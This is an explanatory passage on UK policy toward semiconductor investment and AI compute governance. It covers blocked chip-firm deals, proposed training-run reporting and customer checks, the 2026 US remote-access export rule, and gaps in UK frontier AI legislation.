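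A year later the government ordered the funds to sell. Silicon UK's *UK Rejects Chinese Plea Over Divest Order For Scottish Chip Firm* reports that the government feared British-developed chip technology would pass to China, and that someone could use FTDI's ownership to disrupt critical infrastructure. The High Court rejected the owners' challenge in July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Confirms High Bar to Challenging Government's FDI Decisions*. The infrastructure argument is broader than the Newport one because it concerns chips already installed in other people's equipment.

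More often, ministers attach conditions and let the deal proceed. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) includes orders on Agile Analog, which designs reusable circuits; Paragraf, which makes graphene electronics; and the American company IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing firm. In August 2026 the government made an order on the transfer of University of Birmingham patents to Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company. The patents cover a way of printing chips with beams of atoms, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026).

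RUSI, a defence think tank, published a commentary describing the system as one of "cases, not countries". That description fits the conditions placed on deals, which often apply to British and American buyers, but it fits the outright refusals less well. Chinese or Hong Kong interests were behind six of the seven blocked deals, and the seventh involved Upp, whose owner had Russian shareholders.

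### A separate semiconductor sector

In the 2023 semiconductor strategy, the government promised to review the definitions of two mandatory sectors, "advanced materials" and "computing hardware". Chip companies can fall under either, so a buyer may have to check two long technical lists. The government called for evidence on the Act later that year, reported on the sector definitions in December 2024, and consulted on new ones from July to October 2025.

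The UK government confirmed its decisions on 12 March 2026 in the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Semiconductors will become a separate sector, combining the chip parts of the advanced materials sector with the whole computing hardware sector. Critical minerals and water will also become sectors, bringing the total from 17 to 19. The semiconductor definition will add advanced packaging, in which manufacturers combine several chips in one unit, and more of the design work for processors and memory chips.

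Some respondents wanted the government to leave out mature chip technology. It refused, because chips have both civilian and military uses and many other critical technologies depend on them. The refusal is consistent with the Newport decision, since the factory made mature silicon products and the government worried about what the factory might make later.

The same reforms would add all data centres run by third parties, whatever their size, to the mandatory sectors. The government rejected a minimum size because a single buyer could then build up a large holding by buying many small sites. The rule would cover purchases of data centre companies, not how their customers use the chips. Some respondents suggested thresholds based on computing power for the AI sector, but the government chose to narrow the sector's definition to companies that create or modify AI systems.

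None of this takes effect until ministers make new regulations, which they promised to put before Parliament in 2026. They had not done so by late September, according to RUSI, and do not seem to have done so since. The 2021 definitions therefore still appear to apply to buyers of British chip companies, more than three years after the government promised in the strategy to review them.

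## What UK controls on AI computing power have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed that the UK require companies to report their largest AI training runs or get a licence for them, and require data centres to check who their biggest customers are. They have also suggested safety conditions for users of publicly funded computing power. By early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made any of these a legal duty. It had funded more public chips and data centres for training and running AI systems, and ministers wanted an international agreement before a British AI law. A US rule already provides some control. Since 19 November 2026, British data centres with American AI chips have generally needed a US licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

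### Why chips attract regulators

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and once someone has published them a government can do little to control who uses them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make chips easier to govern. A large AI data centre is hard to hide, since 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The owner can cut off a user's access. Officials can count the chips and look up their speed. Finally, TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, so a rule applied there would reach most of them.

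Compute is also a rough guide to what a model can do. The amount used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, and developers have reliably got more capable models by using more. A rule that applied only to the very largest users could therefore cover the most powerful systems and exempt almost everyone else.

However, officials cannot tell what a data centre is computing just by locating it. Most data centres mix AI with other work, and most AI compute is used to run finished models, not to train new ones. A regulator needs information from the operator or the customer, which is why several of the proposals would impose duties to report or check.

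### The Future of Compute Review

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) was about the supply of computing power. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led its expert panel. The review found that the UK had 1.3% of the world's compute capacity in November 2022 and none of the 25 fastest machines.

The panel made ten recommendations, including one for an exascale computer, which performs more than a billion billion operations a second. It also called for a public AI Research Resource, better access to cloud computing, more specialist skills and stronger security for the machines. In the March 2023 Budget, the government promised about £900 million for the exascale computer and said it would set up the AI Research Resource, according to SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget*.

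*Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues, welcomed the investment but called the review a missed opportunity. The five researchers worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge; the Centre for the Governance of AI; and OpenAI. Their response objected that the review panel had not addressed how to make sure people use compute responsibly. The panel had acknowledged in one short paragraph that compute-intensive AI poses new risks, but recommended nothing about them.

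The gap exists partly because the government had asked the panel what compute the country needed and how to provide it. Still, the government was about to spend public money on machines that could train large models, so it was a natural time to discuss conditions.

### Four ways to govern use

Whittlestone and colleagues suggested four ideas for the government to explore. They did not specify the legal powers, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each idea would work.

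| Proposal | Who it would bind | Trigger | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access to public compute | Users of the AI Research Resource | A request for a large allocation | None beyond control of the facility |
| Reporting or licensing of training runs | AI companies | A run above a very high compute threshold | None for a voluntary pilot; legislation for a duty or a licence |
| Customer checks | Cloud and data-centre companies | A customer using very large amounts of compute for AI development | Legislation, as for banks |
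| Research access to large models | AI companies that agree to take part | A researcher's request | A contract and a budget; legislation to compel a company |

Tiered access would be the easiest control to introduce. Researchers who wanted a large allocation of computing power would have to show responsible use or accept outside scrutiny of the system. Tiered access would not affect companies that have their own chips or can afford to rent them.

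The proposal included no figure for the training-run threshold. The US government set one in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its top speed would take just under five months to perform that many operations. No publicly known model had passed the US threshold by February 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

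Whittlestone and colleagues suggested starting with a voluntary reporting pilot and treated licensing as a possible later step. Officials would learn of training runs through reporting, but a licensing body could also stop them, and would have to decide whether a model was safe enough before the model existed.

Customer checks would copy the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A provider would identify anyone using very large amounts of compute for AI, and might compare names with blacklists or look into the risk of human rights abuses. The checks were expected to affect only a handful of customers. Providers' records could also help officials check what developers reported.

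Giving researchers access to models would not restrict anyone. The AI Research Resource would give academics chips and also pay for them to query companies' existing models over the internet. The paper suggested that this might be a more direct way for academics to scrutinise the most advanced models than training their own.

These proposals would apply whether or not anything crossed a border. A company training a very large model in Wales might have to report it even though its chips never left the country. Shipping H100s to Brazil would require an export licence but would not create a duty under these proposals.

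### Controls built into hardware

Four of the five people who wrote the 2023 response also worked on a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, which had 19 authors and covered enforcement in more detail. One idea in the paper was an international registry of AI chips. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would check the records for missing chips. Each chip might also carry a unique identifier, though it was still unclear how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip.

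Another idea was to limit how many other chips each AI chip can connect to. The largest training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the limit would make such runs difficult while leaving small clusters usable. A further idea was a "start switch" for risky training runs that would work only if several parties agreed, as with some controls on nuclear weapons.

They proposed five safeguards. Governments should exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, protect privacy, and use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. Governments should also regularly review which technologies they control, and build legal and procedural protections into every measure. The authors disagreed about which mechanisms were desirable and described their suggestions as "exploratory", according to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*.

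Britain could do little of this alone. It could make data centres declare their chips, but a full registry would need foreign manufacturers to co-operate. The networking limits would depend mainly on American chip designers.

### Objections and replies

More efficient algorithms make any fixed threshold less effective, because developers can do more with the same chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this problem and added that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute.

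Their answer is that the largest users tend to reach new capabilities first, so governments could steer compute towards defences, such as better cybersecurity, before others can obtain those capabilities cheaply. This is a good argument for watching the largest training runs, but it is weaker once a developer publishes a trained model, because others can then run or adapt the model with far less compute than training it took.

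Smuggling is mainly a problem for export controls. Chatham House says it is reportedly widespread, and that Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serve as grey markets for China. A large training cluster in Britain would be harder to hide because it needs a big building and a grid connection, but a company could rent one abroad. A registry is meant to expose smuggling, but it might also create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". Sastry and colleagues doubted that anyone could secretly make chips close to the state of the art, because they are so difficult to manufacture.

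Monitoring also threatens privacy, since customers' work may contain personal data or trade secrets. Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses a chip for billing. Those records can show that a customer has not used enough compute to train a very large model, without anyone reading the customer's data. Commercial secrecy is harder to protect. A regulator with details of every major training run would be an obvious target for spies, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledged.

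Critics of licensing fear that it would keep out new competitors and let large companies shape the rules. The concern deserves attention because OpenAI employees helped write both the 2023 response and the 2024 paper, although they were not speaking for the company in the 2024 paper. A very high threshold would spare small companies, and Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who co-wrote the 2024 paper, argued that monitoring hardware would help competition authorities keep big technology companies in check. A government could still misuse a power to refuse training runs.

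The UK's small share of the world's chips is the most serious problem for a UK-only scheme. Few of the largest training runs are likely to take place in the country, and a developer could move one elsewhere. Whittlestone and colleagues hoped Britain would lead by example, which was more plausible in early 2023, before the United States and the EU had set their own compute thresholds.

Given the weaknesses of chip controls, Chatham House concluded that the United States and its partners should combine several measures. They could set compute thresholds for training, restrict what users can ask powerful models to do and at what scale, and verify who accesses those models through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to get round all three than any one.

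The training thresholds and cloud checks resemble the 2023 proposals, but Chatham House wanted countries to apply them together because people evade controls through gaps between countries' rules. It also warned that American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure, so the controls would last only as long as the US or Chinese government supported them. The commentary therefore supports the case for an alliance better than the case for a British law.

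### The US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US export law did not stop a data centre from renting chips over the internet to a company that could not lawfully buy them. US officials concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

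The new rule keeps most of that position but also controls how the chips are used. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to a company that is based, or has its ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

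"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), which the UK also uses in its control on AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked data centres, because the limit applies to their combined computing power.

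The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the rule to data centres "wherever located", so an operator in London has to find out who directly or indirectly owns its large customers. If it starts serving a Chinese-owned customer above the threshold, it needs a US licence even for chips it installed years ago. Operators already serving such customers when the rule took effect must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. US officials decide applications case by case.

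British data centres therefore have to make roughly the customer checks that Whittlestone and colleagues proposed, but a foreign government requires them, and for a narrower purpose. The American rule depends on who owns the customer, so a British or American company could use the same chips to train any model. The threshold is also far lower than the 10²⁶ operations that Biden's order set for training runs. A customer using 760 H100s at 40% of top speed would need more than ten years to perform that many.

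The rule shows that a government can attach conditions to computing power in another country. The United States can do this because it controls the supply of chips, and an operator that ignores the rule risks losing access to the next generation of them. Britain has no similar leverage over data centres abroad. The rule also has no enforcement record yet, and Morrison Foerster considers some of its claims about existing data-centre arrangements contestable.

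### What the UK has adopted

The government has acted most clearly on public compute. It set up the AI Research Resource. The new Labour government shelved the exascale computer in 2024 but revived the project in Edinburgh in 2025. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* describes compute as a "critical enabler" of science, industrial competitiveness and sovereign capability. Ministers could attach tiered safety conditions to the AI Research Resource without a new law, but they do not seem to have adopted the idea as policy.

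The AI Security Institute, a public body founded in 2023 that tests companies' models, is the closest the government has come to the proposal for research access. The institute relies on companies' voluntary co-operation, and its testers work for the government, whereas the 2023 proposal was to give academics access.

MPs want to replace some of that voluntary co-operation with law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps. For example, the government has no statutory power to demand access to models or halt their deployment, and companies have no general duty to report AI incidents. The committee also found too few controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models.

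These are domestic rules for AI developers, and none of the ten gaps concerns chip exports. Chatham House expects export controls to remain a key tool, but its commentary is about American controls. Although the committee's concern about training overlaps with the 2023 licensing idea, most of its list concerns what a model can do and how a company handles it, regardless of how much compute went into the model.

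A government amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October 2026, might fill some of the gaps. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials understand AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Smith's (2026) critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. A developer could fall under the bill because an energy company or data centre relied on its model, so the link to compute is indirect. The government still planned to consult industry and make secondary legislation.

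In October, ministers were still struggling to agree how far wider AI legislation should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). By December they had decided to seek common international standards first, through the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, then rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

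Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives some evidence of the size of that risk. It found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has a general AI law and the UK does not, so the gap of four percentage points suggests that such a law might delay or block some releases in Britain, but not most. But developers might be more willing to skip Britain than the EU, because Britain is a smaller market.
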